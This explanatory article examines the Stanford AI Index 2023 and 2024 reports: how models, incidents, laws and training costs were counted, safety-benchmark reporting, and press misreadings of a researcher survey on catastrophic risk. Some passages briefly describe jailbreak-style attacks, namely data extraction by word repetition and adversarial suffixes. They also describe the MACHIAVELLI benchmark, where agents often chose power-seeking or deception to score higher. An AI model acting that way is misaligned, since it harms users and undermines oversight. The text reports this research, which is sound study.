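# The Stanford AI Index reports of 2023 and 2024: headline findings, methods and reception

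## Counts of models, incidents and laws

The AI Index is a yearly statistical report on artificial intelligence from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI, or just HAI). The 2023 and 2024 editions came out in April of those years, the first two springs after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and supplied many of the figures then quoted about AI. Each mostly describes the year before its publication.

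Many of the best-known figures in the AI Index are counts of models, incidents and laws. Each count comes from a list whose maintainers decide what belongs on it and usually keep editing it after the report is published. These later edits make it risky to compare a figure from the 2023 edition with one from the 2024 edition, even when both have the same label.

### Notable models

Epoch AI, a research group that studies the development of advanced AI, maintains the list of models. Its database goes back to the 1950s, and its staff choose the entries by hand. A model can qualify if it beat the best previous result on some task, mattered historically, or is heavily cited by other researchers. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023) used this list for its first headline finding, that industry produced 32 "significant" models in 2022 and universities produced three.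 Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) switched to the word "notable" and counted 51 models from industry, 15 from universities and 21 from collaborations between the two. The newest figures, in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), cover 2025.

| | 2022 (2023 edition) | 2023 (2024 edition) | 2025 (2026 edition) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 32 | 51 | 87 |
| Academia | 3 | 15 | 1 |
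| Industry and academia jointly | 1 | 21 | 5 |
| Other | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | **38** | **89** | **95** |
| United States | 16 | 61 | 50 |
| EU and UK (2026 edition: "Europe") | 12 | 25 | 2 |
| China | 3 | 15 | 30 |

Most of the reported growth in notable models between 2022 and 2023 is an artifact of record-keeping. The first counts were 38 models for 2022, in the 2023 edition, and 89 for 2023, in the 2024 edition, an increase of 134%. In a footnote to the 2024 edition, Stanford HAI warned that Epoch keeps adding new and historic models, so yearly totals might not match those printed the year before. By the 2026 edition, Epoch had 91 models on file for 2022 and 119 for 2023, an increase of 31%. (These totals come from a chart of how developers released each model, and may miss a few that Epoch has not classified.)

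Despite all this, industry leads by a wide margin in every snapshot, though the size of its lead is less certain. In the published figures, industry's share fell from 84% of the models of 2022 to 57% of those of 2023, yet the 2024 report says only that the gap had "slightly narrowed". Presumably the team was using a fuller list for 2022 than the one it had published. If joint models are counted as industry models, the share falls only from 87% to 81%. HAI attributes the lead to frontier models now requiring data, computing power and money that universities do not have.

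A rise in this series means that Epoch's staff found more models worth recording. The series doesn't measure how many models exist or how good they are, and the 2026 edition states that the dataset is "not a census". The latest year's count is also likely to be low because citations take time to build up, especially for university work that becomes notable only when other people build on it. The 2025 count of academic models, currently one, may well rise in a year or two, though not enough to approach industry's 87. Stanford HAI also reports that the number of notable models fell from 98 in 2024 to 95 in 2025. That drop is far smaller than the later additions to the 2022 and 2023 counts, so it could easily disappear as more models are added.

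### National rankings

To rank countries, the AI Index team counts models by where their authors work. A country is credited with a model if at least one author works at an institution there, so a model with authors in London and California counts once for Britain and once for the United States.

The two editions are inconsistent on whether Europe led China in 2022. The 2023 edition puts the European Union and the United Kingdom ahead that year, by 12 models to three. The 2024 edition puts them ahead in 2023, by 25 to 15, and describes this as the first time since 2019 that they had passed China. For that to be true, China must at least have drawn level in 2022, so the balance for that year must have moved by nine or more models in China's favor between the two editions.

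Epoch's additions are the most likely cause. The list for 2022 eventually grew by more than fifty models, and a modest number of Chinese ones among them would have been enough to change the ranking. A change in how the team assigned authors to countries may have contributed. The 2023 edition used the location of an institution's headquarters, while the 2024 appendix allowed a more specific location to override headquarters where a paper gave one. Either way, the claim that Europe had retaken second place rested on a ranking that had already flipped once without any new models coming out. The American lead of 61 models to 25 is much safer, since only a very lopsided set of additions would overturn it.

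By 2025, China was well ahead of Europe for second place. The 2026 edition counts 30 notable models from China and two from Europe, one French and one British.

### Foundation models

The 2024 edition contains a separate count of foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks. The count comes from Ecosystem Graphs, a community resource that Stanford researchers introduced in 2023 to track models, their datasets and the applications built on them. Models are included based on their type and don't have to be judged influential. Stanford HAI took a snapshot in early January 2024 and found 72 foundation models released in 2022 and 149 in 2023.

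Developers released 98 of the 149 models as open models, which in this count means anyone could download and modify the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). Another 23 had limited access, typically through a paid interface, and 28 stayed inside the organizations that built them. The open share had been 44% in 2022 and 33% in 2021. The edition's summary calls the open models "open-source", a looser term than the chapter's, since a company can publish weights without releasing its training code and data.

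The two lists only partly overlap, since at least 60 of the 149 foundation models from 2023 are not among Epoch's 89 notable models for that year. The lists also rank Europe and China differently, although both appear in the same chapter. Europe leads China by 25 to 15 in notable models, while China leads Europe by 20 to 15 in foundation models. HAI notes that Ecosystem Graphs, the source for the foundation model counts, may undercount models from China and South Korea.

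Some of the doubling from 72 to 149 may reflect better record-keeping, because the resource was new in 2023 and its contributors had to fill in earlier years from memory and old announcements. A large real increase is still plausible for the year after ChatGPT. The series is hard to extend to the present because the 2026 edition, in its research chapter, instead reports types of access for Epoch's notable models. Developers offered 45 of the 95 such models of 2025 through a programming interface, the most common form of release. This is not evidence of a retreat from the 98 open models of 2023, because the 2023 figure covers a different population.

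### Publications

The reported number of AI publications fell by about half between the two editions because the counting method changed. The 2023 edition reports 496,010 publications for 2021, and the 2024 edition reports 242,290 for 2022. Both figures come from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, which merges several databases of scholarly work and uses a classifier to identify the papers about AI. Between the two editions, CSET replaced the classifier, dropped Dimensions and the China National Knowledge Infrastructure, a large Chinese collection, and added three other databases.

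The 2024 edition reports that publications grew 1.1% from 2021 to 2022, so its figure for 2021 must be about 240,000, less than half the previous edition's figure for that year. Stanford HAI wrote in a footnote that the numbers "differ slightly". The language coverage is also unclear, since the count covers English and Chinese according to the chapter but an English-language subset according to the appendix. Growth within each edition is still meaningful, and both show the total at least doubling since 2010. The 2026 edition reports that publications continued to grow and that China leads in volume.

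### Incidents

The two editions took their AI incident counts from different sources. The 2023 edition used the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository, which began in 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI and became a public database. The edition's summary says that incidents had "increased 26 times since 2012" and gives two examples from 2022, a fake video of Ukraine's president surrendering and American prisons' use of AI to monitor inmates' calls. The data end in 2021, because the repository takes a long time to vet incidents. The edition's chapter *Technical AI Ethics* (Ngo, 2023) reports 260 incidents and controversies for 2021, 26 times the 2012 level, which puts the 2012 figure at about ten.

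The word "controversies" is broad enough to include disputes about products where the harm is partly a prediction. Ngo's examples include Intel's work on software to read students' emotions over Zoom, and the image generator Midjourney, listed because of criticism over copyright, artists' jobs and privacy.

The 2024 edition went over to the AI Incident Database, a public repository launched in 2020 for cases in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. It reported 123 incidents in 2023 and called this a rise of 32.3 percentage points. That is a misprint for 32.3 percent, a rise from 93 incidents to 123. (Percentage points measure the distance between two percentages, and these are plain counts.)

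The two series are not comparable because the databases use different criteria for including incidents, and neither provides a way to convert between their counts. AIAAIC has 260 entries for 2021, while the AI Incident Database had fewer than 100 for that year, according to Stanford HAI's 2026 edition. Comparing AIAAIC's 260 for 2021 with the AI Incident Database's 123 for 2023 would wrongly suggest that AI incidents had halved just as ChatGPT reached the public.

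Even within the AI Incident Database, counts for past years change. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) explains that the database's editors continually update earlier years. The 2024 edition of the AI Index gave 123 incidents for 2023. The 2025 edition, as quoted by the cybersecurity firm RockCyber, gave 233 for 2024, up 56.4% on 2023, which implies about 149 for 2023. Comparing 233 with the older figure of 123 would give a rise of 89%. The 2026 edition reports 362 incidents for 2025 and again gives 233 for 2024, so comparing the two may set a new count against a year-old one.

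The 32% rise in recorded incidents between 2022 and 2023 could reflect more harm, more complete reporting or both. The count includes only harmful events that someone notices and writes up and that the editors accept. If the share of events recorded had grown from 10% to a little over 13%, the count would have risen by 32% with no increase in harm. Ngo attributes the earlier AIAAIC figures to both wider use of AI and greater awareness of its misuse, and adds that older incidents may be underreported because tracking has improved. Separating the two effects would require data on how the reporting share changed, which neither database tracks. A measure such as incidents per million users would also help, since a technology that many more people use can cause more harm in total even if each use gets safer.

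The 2026 edition adds a second source, an automated monitor that collects incidents from news reports in many languages. It is run by the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. The monitor recorded 435 incidents in January 2026 alone, more than the AI Incident Database accepted for all of 2025. Stanford HAI notes that both sources show a sharp rise despite their different methods. The rise is therefore unlikely to be only a result of how one group of editors selects incidents. But both sources depend heavily on journalism, so more press coverage of AI would raise both counts. HAI also notes that the AI Incident Database leans toward English-language media and prominent cases.

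Actual harm has very likely grown, given how fast use of AI has spread, but the counts do not show by how much. They also do not weigh one incident against another. For example, the 2026 edition uses a single heading for a wave of fake shopping sites that imitated a bankrupt American fabric retailer.

### Laws and regulations

The policy figures mix bills, laws and regulations, which are easy to confuse. A bill is a proposal before a legislature. Most bills never pass, and those that do become laws. A regulation, in the American usage of the AI Index, is a measure from the executive branch, usually a rule that an agency issues under powers Congress has given it.

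For the 2023 edition, the AI Index team searched the legislative records of 127 countries. Stanford HAI reported that the number of bills passed into law containing the phrase "artificial intelligence" rose from one in 2016 to 37 in 2022. In a later year, the team searched for the phrase, translated into local languages, in the titles and text of bills, according to Our World in Data's *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2024* (2025).

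This method is consistent but crude. A defense budget that mentions AI in a few clauses counts as much as a statute devoted entirely to AI, and a law on automated decisions is left out if it doesn't use the phrase "artificial intelligence". The count also omits rules that do not pass through a legislature, which matters most for China. Stanford HAI's 2026 edition counts one Chinese AI law between 2016 and 2025, but the same chapter reports that Chinese regulators issued mandatory labeling rules for AI-generated content in March 2025. A rise from one law to 37 is good evidence that legislators had begun to write about AI, but weak evidence of how tightly they were regulating it.

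The method has since changed. The 2026 edition covers only the G20, a group of large economies, and uses data from Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital legislation. Our World in Data's *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2025* (2026) describes a search for several terms, including "machine learning", followed by an AI-based analysis of the legal texts and manual checks. The United States leads with 25 federal laws over ten years, followed by South Korea with 17 and France and Japan with ten each. Because the countries and search terms differ, these figures do not continue the earlier series that gave 37.

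The 2024 edition describes American regulations ambiguously. Stanford HAI wrote that there were 25 AI-related regulations in 2023, up from one in 2016, and that "the total number" had grown by 56.3% in the last year. This percentage appears to compare the numbers of regulations added each year, although "the total number" sounds like all the AI regulations on the books. A rise from 16 to 25 is 56.25%, which rounds to the printed figure. If adding 25 regulations had raised the existing total by 56.3%, that total would have been 44.4 beforehand, and no whole number near that gives the right percentage.

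Later editions show that 16 and 25 are yearly counts rather than running totals. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) gives 59 regulations introduced in 2024 against 25 in 2023, and the 2026 edition gives 58 for 2025. A running total of everything issued could not fall from 59 to 58. The 56.3% increase therefore means that the federal government issued nine more AI-related regulations in 2023 than in 2022.

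The number of proposed laws rose faster, from 88 federal bills on AI in 2022 to 181 in 2023, according to Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance*, a web summary of the 2024 edition's policy chapter. ChatGPT surely had a lot to do with this, but the timing of the congressional term may have too. A new Congress opened in January 2023. Unpassed bills expire when a Congress ends, so sponsors tend to introduce their proposals, including old ones, in the first year of the next. Comparing 2023 with 2021, also a first year, would be fairer.

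US states have passed far more AI laws than Congress has. The 2025 edition counts 49 state laws for 2023 and 131 for 2024. The 2026 edition counts 150 for 2025, 20 of them from California. Stanford HAI includes only bills whose final text contains "artificial intelligence", and says this probably captures only part of what the states are doing.

These totals don't distinguish measures that add restrictions on AI from measures that reduce them. The 2024 policy chapter sorts regulations by approach and by relevance, as Stanford HAI's contents list shows, but the headline number combines them all. Montana's Right to Compute Act, which Stanford HAI discusses among the state AI laws of 2025, limits what the government may restrict. The federal regulations it highlights for the same year include President Trump's executive order replacing the Biden administration's framework for AI safety and telling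 agencies to undo actions taken under it. They also include an export-control rule on advanced chips and model weights that the Trump administration rescinded in May, four months after its publication.

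## Estimates of training cost and comparisons of safety testing

AI companies seldom publish what they spend on training, so the training costs in the AI Index are researchers' estimates, based on public information about chips and training time. Two estimates for the same model can differ by more than a factor of six.

For the 2023 edition, the AI Index team itself estimated the training costs of 23 language and multimodal models (those that handle more than one kind of data, such as text and images). For the 2024 edition, it worked with Epoch AI, which compiles the list of notable models. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, a group of Epoch AI and AI Index researchers, then recalculated the costs by a different method in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (2024). The figures below are for the final training run, in millions of dollars.

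| Model (developer) | 2023 edition, cloud prices | 2024 edition, cloud prices | Cottier and colleagues, amortized |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 1.8 | 4.3 | – |
| Megatron-Turing NLG (Microsoft and Nvidia) | 11.4 | 6.4 | – |
| PaLM (Google) | 8.0 | 12.4 | – |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | – | 78 | 40 |
| Gemini Ultra (Google) | – | 191 | 30 |

### Training costs at cloud prices

Both editions use the same formula:

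training cost = price per chip-hour × chip-hours

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 chips for 30 days, which is 720,000 chip-hours. Renting an Nvidia V100 chip cost $0.55 an hour in January 2023, so at that price the run would cost $396,000.

The two inputs are hard to find. For the 2023 edition, the team took the hardware and training time from developers' papers where it could. Where a paper gave no training time, the team divided the model's training compute (the number of arithmetic operations that went into training it) by the speed of the chips. Chips run well below their rated speed during training. Developers who disclosed the fraction achieved put it between 30% and 50%, so the team assumed 40% for the others. If the true figure was 30% or 50%, the estimate is off by 25%.

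The rental price can introduce larger errors, because prices fall over time and developers may pay less than the public rate. Stanford HAI therefore tagged each estimate as low, mid or high. It tagged PaLM's estimate "high", meaning the true cost was probably lower, because the team used the public price of Google's chips and Google presumably pays less to use its own. It tagged the estimate for Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 "low" because the team had only a January 2023 price for chips that Baidu had used about two years earlier, when they probably cost more.

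The tags predicted the revisions poorly. The 2024 edition raised the estimate for PaLM, which had been tagged as high, by 55%. It more than doubled GPT-3's estimate and cut the one for Megatron-Turing, the most expensive model in the 2023 edition, by 44%. The later figures are adjusted for inflation, but American consumer prices rose by less than 20% between 2020 and 2023, and adjusting for inflation can't lower an estimate. Most of the change probably came from better information. Epoch AI's researchers searched publications, press releases and technical reports for the type and number of chips, how long they ran and how fully the developer used them.

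Judging by these revisions, a single estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The estimates are still accurate enough to show that costs at the frontier rose steeply. The trend also depends on which models one picks. Stanford HAI estimates that Meta's Llama 2 70B, a well-known 2023 model, cost $3.9 million to train, less than GPT-3 had cost three years earlier.

### Amortized costs

Most large developers own their chips or rent them under private agreements, so public cloud prices tend to overstate what they pay. Cottier and colleagues instead charged each run for the value that its chips lost while it lasted, and then added the cost of energy. Their formula for the hardware is approximately:

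amortized cost = value per chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

Dividing by 8,760, the number of hours in a year, converts chip-hours into chip-years. The 0.32 is the yearly depreciation rate, which the researchers took from how fast new chips improve in performance per dollar. At that rate, a chip keeps about 72% of its value after one year.

In the earlier example, suppose each chip, with its share of the servers and network, is worth $10,000 when the run begins. Over 30 days it loses about $265 in value, so the hardware cost of the run is about $265,000. Buying the hardware would cost $10 million.

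Cloud-price estimates are about twice the amortized ones on average, and the ratio for GPT-4 is similar. For Gemini Ultra the ratio is over six, so it is more expensive than GPT-4 by cloud price but less expensive by amortized cost. Google trained Gemini Ultra on TPUs, chips it designs and rents out but does not sell. The cloud price is what Google would charge an outside customer, and the amortized figure is meant to estimate what the chips cost Google.

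Nobody outside Google knows what its TPU chips cost the company, so the new ranking of Gemini Ultra below GPT-4 is uncertain. For the TPU v4, which was used to train Gemini Ultra, Cottier and colleagues made a low estimate of $2,203 per chip from manufacturing costs and a high estimate of $12,119 from the market price of comparable chips. They used $5,176. Using the high estimate instead would more than double the hardware part of Gemini Ultra's $30 million training cost and put the total back above GPT-4's.

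The two methods give much closer estimates of growth than of cost itself. Cottier and colleagues found that, since 2016, the cost of models that ranked among the ten largest by training compute at release has grown 2.4 times a year by the amortized method and 2.5 times a year at cloud prices, with 90% confidence intervals of 2.0 to 2.9 and 2.1 to 3.1. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), which summarized an earlier version of the results, gave 2.6 for cloud prices. A method that doubles every cost still gives the right growth rate, because the doubling cancels out when comparing years.

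I would be wrong to treat this as two independent confirmations, though.

Both methods use the same estimates of chip-hours, so an error in those estimates that grew over time would distort both growth rates. The choice of models also affects the results. Excluding the TPU models raises the growth in amortized cost to about threefold a year.

In the 2024 edition, Stanford HAI compared Gemini Ultra's $191 million training cost with the roughly $900 that Google spent in 2017 on the original Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. That is a 200,000-fold increase, but the Transformer was a cheap research model even for its time. Growth of 2.5 times a year would have raised costs about 400-fold over the same six and a half years.

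### Costs beyond the final run

Both methods leave out staff, data, buildings, and the experiments and failed attempts that come before the final run. They also leave out the full cost of acquiring the hardware, which Cottier and colleagues estimate at $800 million for GPT-4, 20 times the run's amortized cost of $40 million. The amortized cost measures only what the run used up, so the acquisition cost is a better guide to who could afford to build such a model.

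Cottier and colleagues also estimated the full development cost of four models, including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. They assumed that total computing was 1.2 to 4 times that of the final training run, which brought GPT-4's amortized hardware cost to $90 million. They estimated staff costs from the lists of contributors, 284 people for GPT-4 and 941 for Gemini, and guesses about pay and how much time each person spent. Staff made up 29% to 49% of the total and hardware 47% to 64%. Those shares imply a total of roughly $140 million to $190 million for GPT-4.

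This may explain why Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that GPT-4 cost over $100 million to train. Stanford HAI reports his remark in the same section as its own estimate of $78 million but does not reconcile the two. The figures are compatible if Altman was counting experiments and salaries, but if he meant only the final run, $78 million is too low and $40 million is much too low.

Cottier and colleagues projected that the largest training runs would pass $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continued. That projection used amortized costs. At cloud prices, the cost would reach $1 billion in late 2025 if it grew 2.5 times a year from Gemini Ultra's $191 million in December 2023. Cottier and colleagues also cite an April 2024 interview in which Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said that developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single run that year.

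### Which safety tests developers reported

The 2023 edition's ethics chapter dealt mainly with bias, toxicity and fairness in model outputs. It found that these measures can conflict: language models that did better on certain fairness benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions or tasks) tended to show worse gender bias. Stanford HAI also reported that large models were still toxic and biased, but that training them to follow instructions helped somewhat.

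The 2024 edition replaced this with a broader chapter, *Responsible AI*, which covers privacy, transparency, security and safety as well as fairness. It gives much more space to deliberate attacks. In one study, researchers got ChatGPT to reveal personal information from its training data by asking it to repeat a word forever. In another, researchers automatically generated strings of nonsense that led many models to produce harmful content when added to a request.

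For the new chapter, Stanford HAI compared the tests that five developers reported for their flagship models: OpenAI's GPT-4, Meta's Llama 2, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's Gemini and Mistral AI's Mistral 7B. It looked for five well-known responsible AI benchmarks. TruthfulQA tests whether answers are true, RealToxicityPrompts and ToxiGen test for toxic output, and BOLD and BBQ test for bias.

Meta reported results on three of the five benchmarks, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on two each, and Mistral on none, for a total of nine results out of a possible 25. Three developers used TruthfulQA, and at most two used each of the others. The same developers reported 35 out of a possible 45 results on nine general capability benchmarks.

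This is good evidence that a buyer or regulator could not compare the models' safety from the developers' own reports, but much weaker evidence about how much testing the developers did, since all five mentioned additional internal tests. The five benchmarks also cover a narrow range of problems, so a full set of scores would not have shown whether a model could help with a cyberattack. Stanford HAI suggests several reasons for the gaps, including that old benchmarks become too easy and that developers may choose tests on which their models do well.

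Outside researchers can avoid selective reporting by giving every model the same test, but the results then depend on which test they use. The chapter describes two such comparisons. On Do-Not-Answer, a set of risky requests, Llama 2 gave three harmful responses, the fewest of any model, compared with 16 for Claude and 23 for GPT-4. On a leaderboard based on DecodingTrust, which combines measures of bias, privacy, robustness and other qualities, Claude 2 came first by a wide margin.

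The 2026 edition of Stanford HAI's report found that almost all leading developers reported results on capability benchmarks, but their reporting on responsible AI benchmarks remained spotty.

### Transparency scores

The 2024 edition also presents the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford, Princeton and MIT released in October 2023. They checked public information about ten developers' flagship models against 100 indicators, on topics such as training data, the resources used to build the model and its later applications. The average score was 37 out of 100.

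| Model | Score | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 54 | Claude 2 | 36 |
| BLOOMZ | 53 | Command | 34 |
| GPT-4 | 48 | Jurassic-2 | 25 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 47 | Inflection-1 | 21 |
| PaLM 2 | 40 | Titan Text | 12 |

The three models with downloadable weights (Llama 2, BLOOMZ and Stable Diffusion 2) averaged 51.3, and the seven closed models averaged 30.9. GPT-4, a closed model, scored higher than one of the open models, so releasing a model's weights and disclosing how it was made are separate choices. The scores measure only disclosure, so a developer that openly documented a dangerous model would score well.

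In later rounds of the index, the average score rose to 58 in May 2024 and then fell to 40 in December 2025. The researchers had changed both the indicators and the set of companies by then, so some of the fall may come from a harder test.

### The company survey

Stanford researchers and the consulting firm Accenture surveyed more than 1,000 organizations in February and March 2024 to find out how companies that use AI see its risks. The organizations came from 20 countries and 19 industries, and each had revenue of at least $500 million. Respondents picked the risks relevant to their use of AI from a list of 14, then reported which protective measures they had fully put into practice.

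| Risk | Organizations calling it relevant | Average number of measures in place |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy and data governance | 51% | 2.2 of 6 |
| Security | 47% | 1.94 of 5 |
| Reliability | 45% | 2.16 of 6 |
| Transparency and explainability | 44% | 1.43 of 4 |
| Fairness | 29% | 1.97 of 5 |

Organizations had adopted between 36% and 39% of the measures for each risk. Stanford HAI's summary is that most companies have mitigated only "a small portion of these risks". The survey doesn't quite support that, because it counted measures without assessing how much each one reduces a risk. The answers are also self-reported, and companies have some reason to look careful.

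At least one of the survey's charts seems to contain an error. The worldwide average for security is 1.94 measures, but the regional averages range from 2.24 to 2.46. A worldwide average can't be lower than every regional average.

Respondents largely looked to others to deal with the risks of foundation models. Some 88% agreed that the companies developing them should be responsible for mitigating all associated risks, and 86% agreed that the threat from generative AI called for globally agreed governance.

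### Extreme risks

The 2024 edition lists as a highlight that extreme AI risks "are difficult to analyze". Stanford HAI describes a debate between researchers who want to focus on present harms, such as algorithmic discrimination, and others who worry about possible existential threats. It says it has become hard to tell which claims have a scientific basis and should inform policy, and contrasts "tangible" present risks with "theoretical" existential ones. The chapter itself is less skeptical, pointing out that extreme risks aren't guaranteed not to materialize and recommending that they be monitored while present harms are dealt with.

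*Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), which is in the chapter's reference list, offers an answer to the charge that researchers who study extreme risks are too theoretical. It argues that a model would need certain abilities to cause extreme harm, such as carrying out cyberattacks or manipulating people, and that developers can test for those abilities before a catastrophe happens. They can then test separately whether the model is inclined to use them harmfully. Jack Clark, a co-director of the AI Index, co-wrote the paper.

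This answers part of the objection. Testers can check whether a given model can find and exploit a software flaw. The probability that such abilities would lead to a catastrophe is much harder to estimate, because it also depends on safeguards, who has access and how people respond. Finding no dangerous ability is also less informative than finding one, since testers may have missed an ability that someone else will find.

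The 2024 chapter includes an early example of this kind of testing, the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which puts AI agents through 134 text adventure games and records how often they seek power, deceive others or cause harm. Agents often had to choose between a higher score and ethical behavior, though some training and prompting methods eased the conflict. The benchmark shows that power-seeking and deception, which are central to many of the scenarios that worry these researchers, can be measured, although a text game is very different from a real catastrophe.

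## How the press and policymakers used the reports

The 2023 edition ran to nearly 400 pages and the 2024 edition to about 500, so most people probably learned about them from news stories that covered a few findings. Reporters mostly copied the numbers correctly but were less careful about explaining what they measured, and the meaning of one survey result changed as outlets repeated it.

### Coverage of the 2023 edition

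Stanford HAI's announcement, *2023 AI Index* (2023), highlighted benchmarks that had become too easy, new legislation and AI's effect on science. The trade press focused more on the business findings. Tech Brew's *What businesses can learn from this year's Stanford AI Index* (2023) began with industry overtaking academia, and its subtitle contrasted a fall in private investment with demand for AI skills. According to Stanford HAI, investment fell by 26.7% to $91.9 billion, while the average share of American job postings that listed AI skills rose only from 1.7% to 1.9%. Investment was still 18 times its 2013 level.

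ETCentric's *Enterprise Supplants Academia as Driving Force of AI* also focused on the count of 32 industry models against three from universities. *AI Trends Tracked*, in the newsletter The Batch, reported the 26-fold rise in incidents but dated the 260 incidents to 2022 instead of 2021, the last year in the data. HAI's summary makes this mistake easy, because it illustrates the rise with two incidents from 2022.

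The edition also contained two seemingly opposite statements about who controls AI. Bove's (2023) Fortune story, *A.I. could lead to a ‘nuclear-level catastrophe’*, quoted a passage saying that the technology was "no longer controlled by a small group of actors". In their introduction to the same edition, the co-directors Jack Clark and Ray Perrault wrote that "a small set of private sector actors" increasingly defined AI. Both can be true, since many companies can deploy a generative model but few can afford to train the largest ones, so either quotation alone would mislead readers.

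### The "nuclear-level catastrophe" claim

Bove's headline finding was that about a third of researchers thought AI decisions could lead to a "nuclear-level catastrophe". Many other outlets ran the same claim in the spring of 2023. Stanford HAI had not promoted the figure, which is missing from the edition's top ten takeaways and the highlights of its public opinion chapter. It appears on page 337, where HAI wrote that "only 36%" of researchers held this view, compared with 73% who expected revolutionary change.

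The survey came from *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* by Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), a team from New York University, the University of Washington and Johns Hopkins, not Stanford. They polled researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language, in May and June 2022. Felton (2022), in *A Third Of AI Researchers Think AI Could Cause "Catastrophic" Outcomes*, reported the result that September, two months before ChatGPT came out. The result drew new attention in April 2023, when it appeared under Stanford's name shortly after an open letter called for a six-month pause in developing more powerful AI.

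Respondents had to agree or disagree that it is "plausible" for "decisions made by AI or machine learning systems" to cause a catastrophe this century that is "at least as bad as an all ...".

Respondents could reasonably call such a catastrophe plausible whether they put the chance at 2% or 50%. The 36% therefore measures how many respondents took the risk seriously, not how likely they thought it was. The statement mentions nuclear war only as a measure of severity, so respondents could agree without believing that AI would launch missiles.

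Michael and colleagues offered four answers, from "agree" to "disagree", with no neutral option, and told people to pick a side if they leaned even slightly. The 36% includes both people who agreed and people who weakly agreed. It excludes anyone who called the question ill-posed, felt too poorly informed or preferred not to answer. Those answers made up less than 20% of responses on every question, so between about 29% and 36% of all respondents agreed at least weakly.

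The sample was small and self-selected. Although 480 people completed the survey, Michael and colleagues based their results on the 327 who had co-authored at least two recent papers at the main NLP venues. That was about 5% of the 6,323 people who qualified, and 36% of 327 is fewer than 120 people. Stanford HAI gave the sample as 480 and mentioned that 68% met the publication requirement, but did not explain that the percentages came only from that group.

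With 327 respondents, chance alone could move the result by about five percentage points either way, but self-selection is a bigger concern. About 58% of respondents worked in the United States, compared with 35% of the members of the field's professional association, and 3% were in China, compared with 9% of members. Respondents most commonly heard about the survey on Twitter. It's hard to tell which way self-selection pushed the result, because people worried about AI and people annoyed by such worries may both have been keener to respond.

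Some respondents told Michael and colleagues that "all-out nuclear war" was too strong and that they would have agreed with milder wording, so the 36% probably understates how many had serious concerns about AI. Others objected to the idea that AI makes decisions at all, since people choose the data, the design and the uses. Most respondents (87%) expected NLP research to do more good than harm, and 23% of all respondents believed both this and that a catastrophe was plausible.

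Part of the later confusion comes from the short labels the survey team gave its questions. Respondents never saw these labels, but Stanford HAI used them in its charts and text.

| Short label | Agreed | Full statement, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| AI decisions could cause nuclear-level catastrophe | 36% | Such a catastrophe is plausible this century |
| AI could soon lead to revolutionary societal change | 73% | Automation could plausibly change society this century as much as the Industrial Revolution did |
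| Recent progress is moving us toward AGI | 57% | Recent work on large models is a significant step toward AGI |
| AGI is an important concern | 58% | NLP researchers should give priority to understanding AGI, including its benefits |

The survey team deliberately left artificial general intelligence (AGI) undefined. The label for societal change is probably the worst, because it replaced a period of almost eighty years with "soon", a word Bove repeated. A month later, Fortune (2023) reported that 57% thought research was "quickly" moving toward AGI, although the survey statement did not mention speed.

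Other outlets made their own errors. Futurism wrote that Stanford had conducted the survey, and The Jerusalem Post credited it to HAI. Bove at one point called the respondents "Stanford researchers". Gizmodo's *A bunch of AI researchers* described them as AI researchers from all over the world, omitting that most were American and that the survey covered only one field. The Jerusalem Post also mistook the comparison with nuclear war for a prediction about nuclear technology, and asked how AI could lead to a nuclear catastrophe.

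IT-Online made the largest change, citing the company Atlas VPN for the claim that more than a third of "credible AI experts" believed AI "will cause" such a catastrophe this century. The survey did not include that answer as an option.

Fox News gave the most careful account, despite its headline. Koberg (2023), in *Researchers predict artificial intelligence could lead to a 'nuclear-level catastrophe'*, credited three universities, quoted nearly the whole statement and noted that more respondents disagreed than agreed. But Koberg changed "plausible" to "possible", which is easier to agree with. Futurism kept a different caveat, that the question covered decisions by AI and not deliberate misuse by people, but reported that only 41% thought AI should be regulated, although the statement was about regulating NLP.

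The survey is still decent evidence that, before ChatGPT, a substantial minority of active NLP researchers took catastrophic risk from AI seriously, but it isn't evidence of what AI researchers in general predicted.

### Coverage of the 2024 edition

The cost of training drew much of the attention in 2024. In the Fortune newsletter *U.S. tech companies dominate the generative AI boom*, Lazzaro (2024) reported the estimates of $191 million for Gemini Ultra and $78 million for GPT-4, and used them to explain why American technology companies were so far ahead. Cost explains companies' lead over universities well, but it explains less of the United States' lead over other countries, which also depends on where developers can raise money. In 2022, private AI investment in the United States was about 3.5 times that in China, according to Stanford HAI.

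ZDNET's *Gen AI training costs soar yet risks are poorly measured* (2024) reported the costs alongside the edition's comparison of safety benchmarks. Both outlets called the cost figures estimates, but neither mentioned that they were based on public cloud prices. Readers needed that caveat most, because Cottier and colleagues' amortized estimate for Gemini Ultra was less than a sixth of the Index's.

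ZDNET's headline about poorly measured risks also went somewhat beyond the evidence. The article was more precise, explaining that developers reported results on different responsible AI benchmarks, which made their models hard to compare. It left out that all five developers had mentioned additional internal tests. Outsiders could not check the quality of those tests, but because they existed, "poorly reported" is a safer description than "poorly measured".

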